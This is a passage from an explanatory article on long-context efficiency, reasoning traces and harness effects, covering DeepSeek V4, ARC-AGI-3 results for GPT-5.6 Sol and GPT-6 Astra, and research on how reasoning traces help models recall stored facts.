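It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from compression. Xu and colleagues describe recall as very stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. GPT-5.4 also kept up with its successor to about that length and then declined, so a drop like this doesn't have to come from compression and could also come from too little training on very long texts. To isolate the effect of compression, DeepSeek would have to train the same model on the same data with ordinary attention, which would be very expensive.

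When DeepSeek rounded the indexer's scores to save time, the indexer still picked 99.7% of the same entries. This shows that the rounding is harmless, but not that the indexer was picking the right entries before.

On LongBench v2, the set of difficult questions about long texts, V3.2's base model scored 40.2%, V4-Flash's 44.7% and V4-Pro's 51.5%. V4-Flash did better than V3.2 with a much smaller cache and about a third of the active weights. However, DeepSeek had also added more long documents, such as scientific papers, to the training data, so the comparison shows only that any harm from compression was smaller than the combined benefit of the other changes.

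### Recall with and without a reasoning trace

DeepSeek also tested each V4 model in three modes. In one, the model answers without a reasoning trace. In High and Max, it writes a trace first, and Max's traces are longer. DeepSeek considers CorpusQA, another test with million-token inputs, closer to real use.

| Model and test | No trace | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, MRCR | 37.5% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
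| V4-Pro, MRCR | 44.7% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| V4-Flash, CorpusQA | 15.5% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
| V4-Pro, CorpusQA | 35.6% | 56.5% | 62.0% |

V4-Pro gains almost 39 points on MRCR when it can write a reasoning trace. It compresses the prompt in the same way in every mode, so the gain can't come from preserving more of the text. Much of what the model seemed unable to recall without a trace was already in the cache, but the model needed intermediate steps to retrieve it. This fits the suspicion that much of Opus 4.6's high MRCR score came from a very large thinking budget.

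The modes may differ in more than the trace, though. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different levels of effort and then merged their skills into one model, so the mode that answers immediately was trained differently. But a difference this large is hard to attribute to training alone, and it appears in both models and on both tests. V4-Flash with a trace beats V4-Pro without one by more than 30 points on MRCR, so the reasoning setting can affect long-context scores more than the choice of model.

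Beyond a certain point, longer traces do little for recall. Going from High to Max gains V4-Pro 0.2 points on MRCR, but 11 points on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems (27.4% to 38.3%). Finding a passage apparently takes a limited number of steps, whereas a hard proof can use many more.

### From tokens to completed tasks

A trace costs tokens, so a model with cheap tokens is not necessarily cheap to use. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) distinguishes methods that lower the cost of each token, such as V4's attention, from methods that lower the number of tokens the model has to read. The two can be combined. What a user ultimately pays for is a finished piece of work, and its cost also depends on how often the model succeeds:

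cost per completed task = cost per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

This assumes that the user can recognize a failed attempt and that each new attempt has the same chance of success.

For example, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists GPT-5.4 at $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30. Suppose GPT-5.4 writes 40,000 tokens per attempt at some task and succeeds 60% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of the prompt, an attempt costs $0.60 and a completed task $1.00. If GPT-5.5 needs only 20,000 tokens, an attempt also costs $0.60. If it succeeds 75% of the time, a completed task costs $0.80. The token price has doubled, and the work has become 20% cheaper. (The token counts and success rates are invented.)

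The smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, can outscore the larger V4-Pro by writing more. On problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, V4-Flash reached a rating of 3,052 at Max effort, while V4-Pro reached 2,919 at the lower High setting. In April, output tokens cost $0.28 per million for V4-Flash and $3.48 for V4-Pro, so Flash was also cheaper unless it needed more than about 12 times as many tokens.

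More reasoning tokens can make up for weaker problem solving, but they can't supply facts that the smaller model never stored. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 34.1% at Max effort, while V4-Pro scored 45.0% without any reasoning trace. Xu and colleagues attribute the knowledge gap to V4-Flash having fewer weights.

Using more tokens can also be worthwhile. DeepSeek compared two ways for V4-Pro to answer questions with web search. In the simpler one, the system retrieves search results and gives them to the model. In the other, the model decides what to search for and which pages to open, making about 16 tool calls per question. The second method used 31% more input tokens and 17% more output tokens on average. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of 869 questions, its answers were better 62% of the time and worse 18% of the time, and the rest were ties.

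Long tasks raise costs in another way, because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, Franzen (2026) gives the model's off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for input already in the cache, and $0.60 for output. An agent that takes 100 steps with a history of 200,000 tokens reads 20 million tokens, which would cost $3.00 at the price for new input but only $0.06 from the cache.

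OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 47% less time per task. Users get results sooner, but we can't tell why from the time alone. Astra may take fewer steps, write less at each step, or run on more or faster chips. Fewer steps would also make the task cheaper, while more chips could make it more expensive.

### What prices can and can't show

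Prices are the most convenient evidence of efficiency because companies publish them and rarely publish their costs, but they are easy to misread. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* reports that in May 2026, a month after releasing V4-Pro, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount permanent. The top price fell from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens. A researcher who estimated progress from prices would record a fourfold gain in efficiency within weeks, although customers were getting the same model. DeepSeek may have found ways to run it more cheaply, or it may have accepted a lower margin to win customers.

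DeepSeek is phasing out V4-Pro and since September 14 has sent requests for it to V4.1-Flash, at the new model's prices. Franzen reports that these prices double at peak hours. Output then costs $1.20 per million tokens, more than the $0.87 that V4-Pro cost after the cut in May, while new input is cheaper than V4-Pro's at any hour. A customer who mostly has the model read documents will probably save money, but one who has it write long answers at peak hours could pay more, despite the smaller cache. That customer might still pay less if V4.1-Flash needs fewer tokens or fewer attempts.

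A price trend therefore mixes changes in hardware, profit margins and the models themselves. Comparing computation directly is a safer way to estimate algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computation a better method needs for the same result. The base models of V3.2 and V4-Flash allow a rough comparison. On short texts, computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of active weights, which fell from 37 billion in V3.2 to 13 billion in V4-Flash. V4-Flash still scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' tests.

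That suggests about the same ability, or slightly more, for a third of the computation. But DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the new architecture and training methods, and doesn't separate their effects. The gain also varies by task. Among programming benchmarks, V4-Flash's base model scored 7 points higher than V3.2's on HumanEval but 7 points lower on BigCodeBench.

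## The same model with and without its earlier reasoning: ARC-AGI-3

MRCR and GraphWalks give a model all the text at the start. In a long task, much of what a model has to remember is what it tried, what happened and what it concluded earlier in the task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, is a good test of this kind of memory because both OpenAI and the makers of the games have run the same model on them with and without the model's earlier reasoning.

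### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, depending on the game, and then sees the new grid. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

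The designers kept out letters, numbers and recognizable objects such as flowers, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. To check that the games were novel, they looked for a single program that could solve two of them and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. If they found one, the two games were probably too similar. A model therefore has to discover the rules by playing, because it can't retrieve them from its weights. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people finished.

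The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people. If a typical successful player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for models that beat the human count. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first three levels, at twice the human count, scores 25% × 6/15 = 10%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human count on a level.

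Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score, although the extra tokens cost money.

The foundation published 25 of the games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for exploring unknown environments, reports that they have 183 levels in total. Official scores come from another 55 games, the semi-private set, which are harder and use different mechanics. The remaining 55 are for a competition. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, when ARC-AGI-3 came out.

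### What the harness dropped

ARC Prize used the same plain harness, now called the Standard harness, for every model. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn. The harness had no tools.

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, and published what it found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness kept the model's replies, which contained its past moves and some brief notes, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. If the model used several thousand tokens to work out that a yellow block opens a gate, and then replied only with its next move, it had to work this out again on the next turn.

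The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 grids. In one public game, human players need about 50 actions for the sixth level, so a model could easily lose the start of a level before finishing it.

The loss of earlier reasoning may also explain some earlier failures. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly saw that objects moved as mirror images, but then kept reconsidering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations into a theory, but a player who forgot his reasoning after every move might well behave the same way.

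That explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because better memory alone wouldn't have fixed its mistake. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be finished despite that mistake, but the second required the real mechanic. Opus 4.7 carried its false belief into the second level, built on it, and never recovered.

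### GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept

OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it compacted old messages instead of deleting them. ChatGPT and Codex both use these settings.

The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

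The token savings are what one would expect if the model no longer had to rediscover the rules. Suppose that working out the rules takes 5,000 tokens and choosing a move takes 1,000. Over 100 moves, a model that starts afresh each time writes 600,000 tokens, while a model that remembers the rules writes 105,000, or a little over a sixth. (These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did observe that the model spent less time thinking before each action.)

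The tripled score may overstate the improvement. The formula squares the ratio of actions, so a model that completed the same levels in 41% fewer actions would also go from 13.3% to about 38.3%. The game with six finished levels shows that GPT-5.6 Sol did solve new levels, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from new levels and how much from fewer actions.

OpenAI publishes only the combined result for retained reasoning and compaction, not a separate score for each. It says retained reasoning led to more coherent strategies, and compaction further raised the score and reduced output tokens. The Standard harness removed information, but it also put GPT-5.6 Sol in a situation unlike its training, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view. Some of the loss could have come from the unfamiliar setup.

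Both runs used the same weights, so the 25-point gain can't be a new ability in the model. It is also hard to call it a gain in memory rather than reasoning, because access to earlier thoughts made longer reasoning possible. Each step in a reasoning trace can build on the ones before, but the Standard harness discarded the trace after every action. With the trace kept, the model could use conclusions from its tenth move to reach new ones at its fiftieth.

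### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran a larger comparison when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The comparison used the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, a second harness that retains reasoning between requests and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort OpenAI offers.

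| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

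Going from low to max effort raised Astra's score by 45 points on the Standard harness but by less than one point on the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than its best score on the Standard harness. The simplest explanation is that much of Astra's thinking on the Standard harness went into reconstructing what it had already worked out. With enough effort, it could partly make up for the lost reasoning, but keeping the reasoning worked better and cost less.

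However, scores on the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that extra thinking couldn't raise them much. Astra at low effort had only two points left to gain. On harder games, effort might matter a great deal even with a good memory.

Surprisingly, Astra cost more to run on the Provider Adapter with every step down in effort, from $17,332 at max to $23,457 at none. It probably made more moves when it thought less about each one, and each extra move requires another request with a long history attached. This is a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't break down the costs. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness.

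### Why no effort beat low effort

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to none and only 17.5% with effort set to low. ARC Prize does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the harness discards private reasoning and carries replies forward. With effort set to none, Astra may have reasoned in its replies, which kept that reasoning available for later moves. At low effort, it may have reasoned briefly in private and replied with little more than its move, so that reasoning was lost.

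If that is what happened, Astra had less private thinking but more memory at "none", and the extra memory helped more than the lost thinking would have. At medium effort and above, Astra would have had enough tokens to rebuild the missing reasoning each time. Longer replies make a longer history, which would explain the high cost at "none", but a larger number of moves would also explain it. Comparing the length of Astra's replies at the two settings would be an easy check.

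In the table's bottom row, the score at "none" rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If Astra produces no private reasoning at "none", the adapter has no reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses would have to account for the whole gain. Of all the results, this comes closest to separating the effects of the two settings, and it suggests that losing old history did at least as much damage as losing the reasoning. But "none" may not turn off all hidden reasoning, in which case the comparison can't separate the two effects.

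### How much was the harness and how much the model

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra let us compare the effect of better memory with the effect of a better model.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra. Changing the model added more. Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness and by about 62 with the better settings, even though Astra played the harder games. So the harness can't explain most of the progress from July to September.

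Part of that progress could still come from a kind of better memory. On the Standard harness, a model's memory depends on the notes it writes, and good notes mean it has less to work out again. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. In one game, Astra invented an algebraic shorthand in which "9−=(39,4)" recorded where to click to shorten the mechanism of color 9. It also wrote down multi-step plans, such as which mechanisms to extend or retract and in what order.

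But notes can't explain the 62-point lead where both models kept their reasoning, so Astra must have been better there at finding the rules, planning its moves or both. At max effort on the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood how a game works. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games.

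Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize warns in its paper that a developer could generate many lookalike games and train a model on them, which would raise its scores without making it better at anything else. The semi-private games differ from the public ones to make this harder. OpenAI says its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement is about the harness, not the training data.

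Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, far more than the roughly $13 per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its human testers.

### Which score counts

ARC Prize built the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions. The harness gives a model all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The human testers had no scratch pad either.

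OpenAI objects that tests of this kind always measure the harness along with the model, and that a plain harness is not necessarily neutral. OpenAI's models rely on private reasoning that stays available from step to step, so discarding it hurts their performance more than it would for a model that writes its reasoning into its replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the dispute was also about whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older interface without features that Claude's interface already offered.

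Chollet accepted much of the objection. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He said that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but that this was acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

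For someone choosing a product, the Provider Adapter score is more useful, since nobody has to run Astra with its reasoning deleted after every step. The Standard score better shows how well a model keeps its own records. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%. The Decoder's headline in July had a similar problem, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder, semi-private ones.

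By November, the strongest models were at or near the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page does not identify the harness used for each score. The 99.95% for GPT-6 is clearly the Provider Adapter result, while the 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is the Standard one, so the rise in the column from July to November reflects a change of harness as well as better models.

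Smaller models are still far behind, and their scores show that solving puzzles on a single page is different from learning a game. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a rule from a few worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only two points better on the earlier test, but scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Either Sonnet is much better at exploring and keeping track of what it finds, or the two models had different harnesses.

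### Harnesses made for the games

The Provider Adapter uses general settings. A harness designed for ARC-AGI-3 can include much more help. To test how well such help transfers to other games, ARC Prize early on hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

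*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that performance on games the designers had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't. This example is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because The Decoder describes the high-scoring game as a known one, but neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper names as targets. If the Duke team worked only from those three, its harness transferred to one new game and failed on another. The result still shows that a good strategy can raise a model's score on a game from zero to nearly perfect without changing its weights.

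Later harnesses did better with fairly simple tools. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports scoring 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. Its harness saves each grid to a log file. When the model needs a new plan, it can search the log, write and run programs to test an idea, and save a list of moves for the harness to carry out. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. The published code starts a new agent for each plan, so the model has to get most of what it learned earlier from the files.

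Opus 5's official score is 30.16%. Memory alone doesn't explain the difference between that and its score with Strands, because Strands gave the model programming tools as well as a log, and its result is from the easier public set of 25 games. ARC Prize puts little weight on scores from that set, and to show why, it released a harness that gets 100% by replaying human players' moves.

The log seems to be an efficient form of memory. Strands, which built on a research harness called PRO-LONG, reports that PRO-LONG used about a fifth as many billed tokens as two specialized harnesses with similar scores, because the model retrieved only the relevant parts of its history. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move, and it checked its predictions against what happened.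 Once Astra has stored a rule as a working program, it doesn't need to work the rule out again, and the program also does some of the reasoning.

### Notes instead of repeated summaries

Compaction works well in these games because a player needs to remember only a few rules, the effects of the controls and the current plan. A large programming job has many more details that could matter later, and the model has to write its summary before it is clear which ones will.

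Suppose an agent tries to speed up a database query by adding an index, but the change fails because the test server runs an old version of the database. A summary might include only the fact that the index didn't help. If someone later upgrades the server, the agent has no reason to try the index again. Repeated compaction makes this worse because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving ten rounds is about 35%.

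OpenAI introduced a different method in Codex along with Astra. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing the whole history into a single summary. It can also search the earlier windows, so if its notes leave out why the index failed, it can still find the original test output. OpenAI released the feature as an experiment and planned to make it the default for Astra.

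Old windows help only if the model searches them. If nothing in the current window mentions a failed fix, the agent may try it again without searching. A long project also produces many similar test results and several versions of each requirement, so a search can confuse near-duplicates, as models do on MRCR. OpenAI has not published scores for Codex with and without the notes.

### From puzzle games to long tasks

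Like a player of ARC-AGI-3, an agent that works for hours on a software project tries things, learns from the results and has to use what it learned many steps later. If its harness loses that information, the agent will repeat old mistakes, use tokens to work things out again, and look less capable than it is.

The size of the effect in these games is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a rule the player has found stays true. In a real project, colleagues change the code and clients change their minds, which can make old reasoning misleading. A model that retains all of its reasoning might keep relying on an outdated conclusion, much as Opus 4.7 kept relying on its theory about the click.

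The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Time horizons have grown quickly, although METR cautions that its tasks are neater than most real work and that its estimates have wide margins of error.

A longer time horizon could come from better memory, better problem solving, or fewer careless mistakes over many steps. The figure describes a model and its harness together, so it doesn't show how much each of these contributed. To find out how much memory contributes, researchers would have to give one model the same long tasks with and without its earlier reasoning and notes, as OpenAI did with the games.

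## Recalling facts by thinking first

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models did better when they kept their earlier reasoning, because they could build on what they had already worked out. Models also answer more factual questions, such as "Who wrote this novel?", correctly after writing a reasoning trace. This is surprising because such questions have no intermediate steps, so one would expect a model either to have the answer in its weights or not.

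Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference in its score can't come from stored knowledge. None of the models could search the web.

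The questions came from two sets. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions on subjects from politics to music. EntityQuestions has questions made from templates, and the researchers drew 250 from each of four templates: who wrote a given work, who someone is married to, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician.

The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A reasoning trace raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets. With one attempt per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. The gap often widened with more attempts. In the best case, pass@k nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

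If a trace only made likely answers more reliable, the gap would shrink as k grew, as it usually does in studies of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a trace unlocks answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable. Such answers need not be impossible without a trace, since an answer with a 0.5% chance per sample will fail to appear in 100 samples about 61% of the time.

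Guessing could inflate the SimpleQA Verified scores at high k, because 22% of the answers are dates and another 19% are numbers, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. But the gain also appears on the four EntityQuestions templates, which were chosen because their answers are hard to guess, even with a single attempt.

Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions, 903 need only one step, and the gain was no larger on questions labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on the rest. But few questions have those labels, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

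### A trace with nothing in it

A reasoning trace may help recall by giving the model more room to compute, whatever the words are. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

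The model might perform better in reasoning mode because it had more training in that mode, so the researchers also ran it in reasoning mode with a single "Let me think." It consistently performed better with the long filler than with the short one, so the length itself helped.

It is a little strange that filler works, because its words are fixed in advance and can't carry intermediate results forward as an ordinary trace does. But filler adds more positions in the text at which each layer can process the question, and attention can draw on the keys and values from all of them when the model answers.

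On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined at 4,000 and beyond. Filler never matched the model's real traces across the full range of k, but it came close with a single attempt (26.2% against roughly 28%, and 55.4% against roughly 57%). So most of the single-attempt gain doesn't seem to depend on the trace's content, which matters more for answers that the model rarely finds.

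### The tenth king of Nepal

When Gekhman and colleagues read the real traces, they found few logical derivations. The traces mostly contained candidate answers, descriptions of searches the model couldn't run, and related facts. The researchers suspected that the related facts help the model retrieve the answer, an effect they call factual priming.

To isolate the effect of the recalled facts, the researchers had another model extract the facts from each reasoning trace. They removed any that only repeated the question and any that linked the question to the answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts in the prompt, with reasoning turned off. For comparison, they gave it filler of the same length.

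One of the questions was "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" The model's trace listed all ten kings in order, and the filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth.

| What the model had before it answered | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Only the question | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
| Its full reasoning trace | Birendra (correct) |
| The extracted facts, reasoning off | Birendra (correct) |
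| Filler as long as the facts, reasoning off | Prithvi Bir Bikram, the seventh king (wrong) |

With the list in its context window, the model no longer has to connect "10th" directly to a name. It only has to know who came after Mahendra, which probably appeared much more often in its training text. The example is favorable because the model can count through the kings step by step, which it can't do for a question like "Who is the author of this book?"

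On both question sets, lists of facts clearly beat filler of the same length, with reasoning on or off, and recovered most of the pass@k gain from full traces. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with a fact list worked just as well and used far fewer tokens.

The lists may sometimes have given the answer away, because the filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that contained the answer, the lists helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

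### False facts along the way

A model that primes itself by recalling facts can be misled if those facts are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question, and discarded traces whose facts it couldn't verify.

On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

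Part of that difference arises because obscure questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten flawed and ten sound traces. They plotted the accuracy of flawed traces against that of sound ones. The resulting lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, while a slope of 1 would be consistent with no effect. The relationship persists but looks considerably weaker than in the raw figures. It is still a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether inserting false facts into sound traces changed the answers.

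They then simulated a system that keeps only the better traces. On SimpleQA Verified, keeping only traces that mention facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring all the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same steps raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%.

This is not very practical as it stands, because the checker uses web search, and a system with web search could just look up the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest instead rewarding traces whose facts are correct during training, so that the model learns to produce such traces without a checker.

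### Facts in the weights that a question doesn't reach

If a trace helps a model retrieve facts, the weights must contain many facts that the model can't produce when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, it is given the passage that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words. It then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact, without a reasoning trace. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the answers to either task are correct. To count as known, it must pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage. Two are in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two are in reverse, such as which band played its first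 gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without thinking first, but only 11% to 12% when they thought first.

The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72% of the time. The passage may also contain clues that let the model infer the missing name, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed.

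The share of missed facts that models can produce with a trace depends less on these definitions. With a trace, models trained to reason produced 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those that had failed the storage test. If traces mainly helped models work out answers from other knowledge, the difference would probably be smaller. It would not disappear, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

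Rare facts benefit most from thinking first. Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. The model had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without a reasoning trace, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A trace added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

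Smaller models more often fail to store the facts at all. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored was 85% for the model with 1 billion weights and 23% for the one with 27 billion. A reasoning trace can't do much to recover a fact the model never stored, which fits DeepSeek's finding that longer reasoning did not make up for V4-Flash's weaker factual knowledge.

### Training a model to recall

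Developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and programming, so the models' reasoning traces may not be well suited to recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions from real Google searches.

Forcing three open models to start with an empty reasoning trace lowered their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 15 points on TriviaQA, while a model with 1.5 billion weights lost less than one. Gekhman and colleagues found that weaker models gained more from a trace in relative terms, but the weakest model they tested had 32 billion weights. A very small model may store too little knowledge for a trace to help it recall.

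Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across the three open models and GPT-5.2. On mathematics, it slightly lowered the open models' scores. Ma and Hewitt take this difference as evidence that models already reason well about mathematics by default but not about their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit that pattern, because it gained about as much on mathematics (1.2 points) as on the factual questions.

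Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning. An exact answer earned one point, a response that contained the answer along with other text earned half a point, and the wrong format incurred a small penalty. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning trace.

| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
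| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA is too small to distinguish from chance. The other gains are statistically significant, and those on Natural Questions and HotpotQA show that what the model learned carries over to questions outside TriviaQA. Training the model on its own correct traces, without reinforcement learning, helped much less, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA.

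The traces hardly changed with training. Their average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model went back and forth between Rabindranath Tagore and a supposed Pakistani writer called Abdul Hamid, and answered Hamid. The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." In many cases like this one, training seems to have made the model produce the right name sooner, with little or no reasoning first.

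### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

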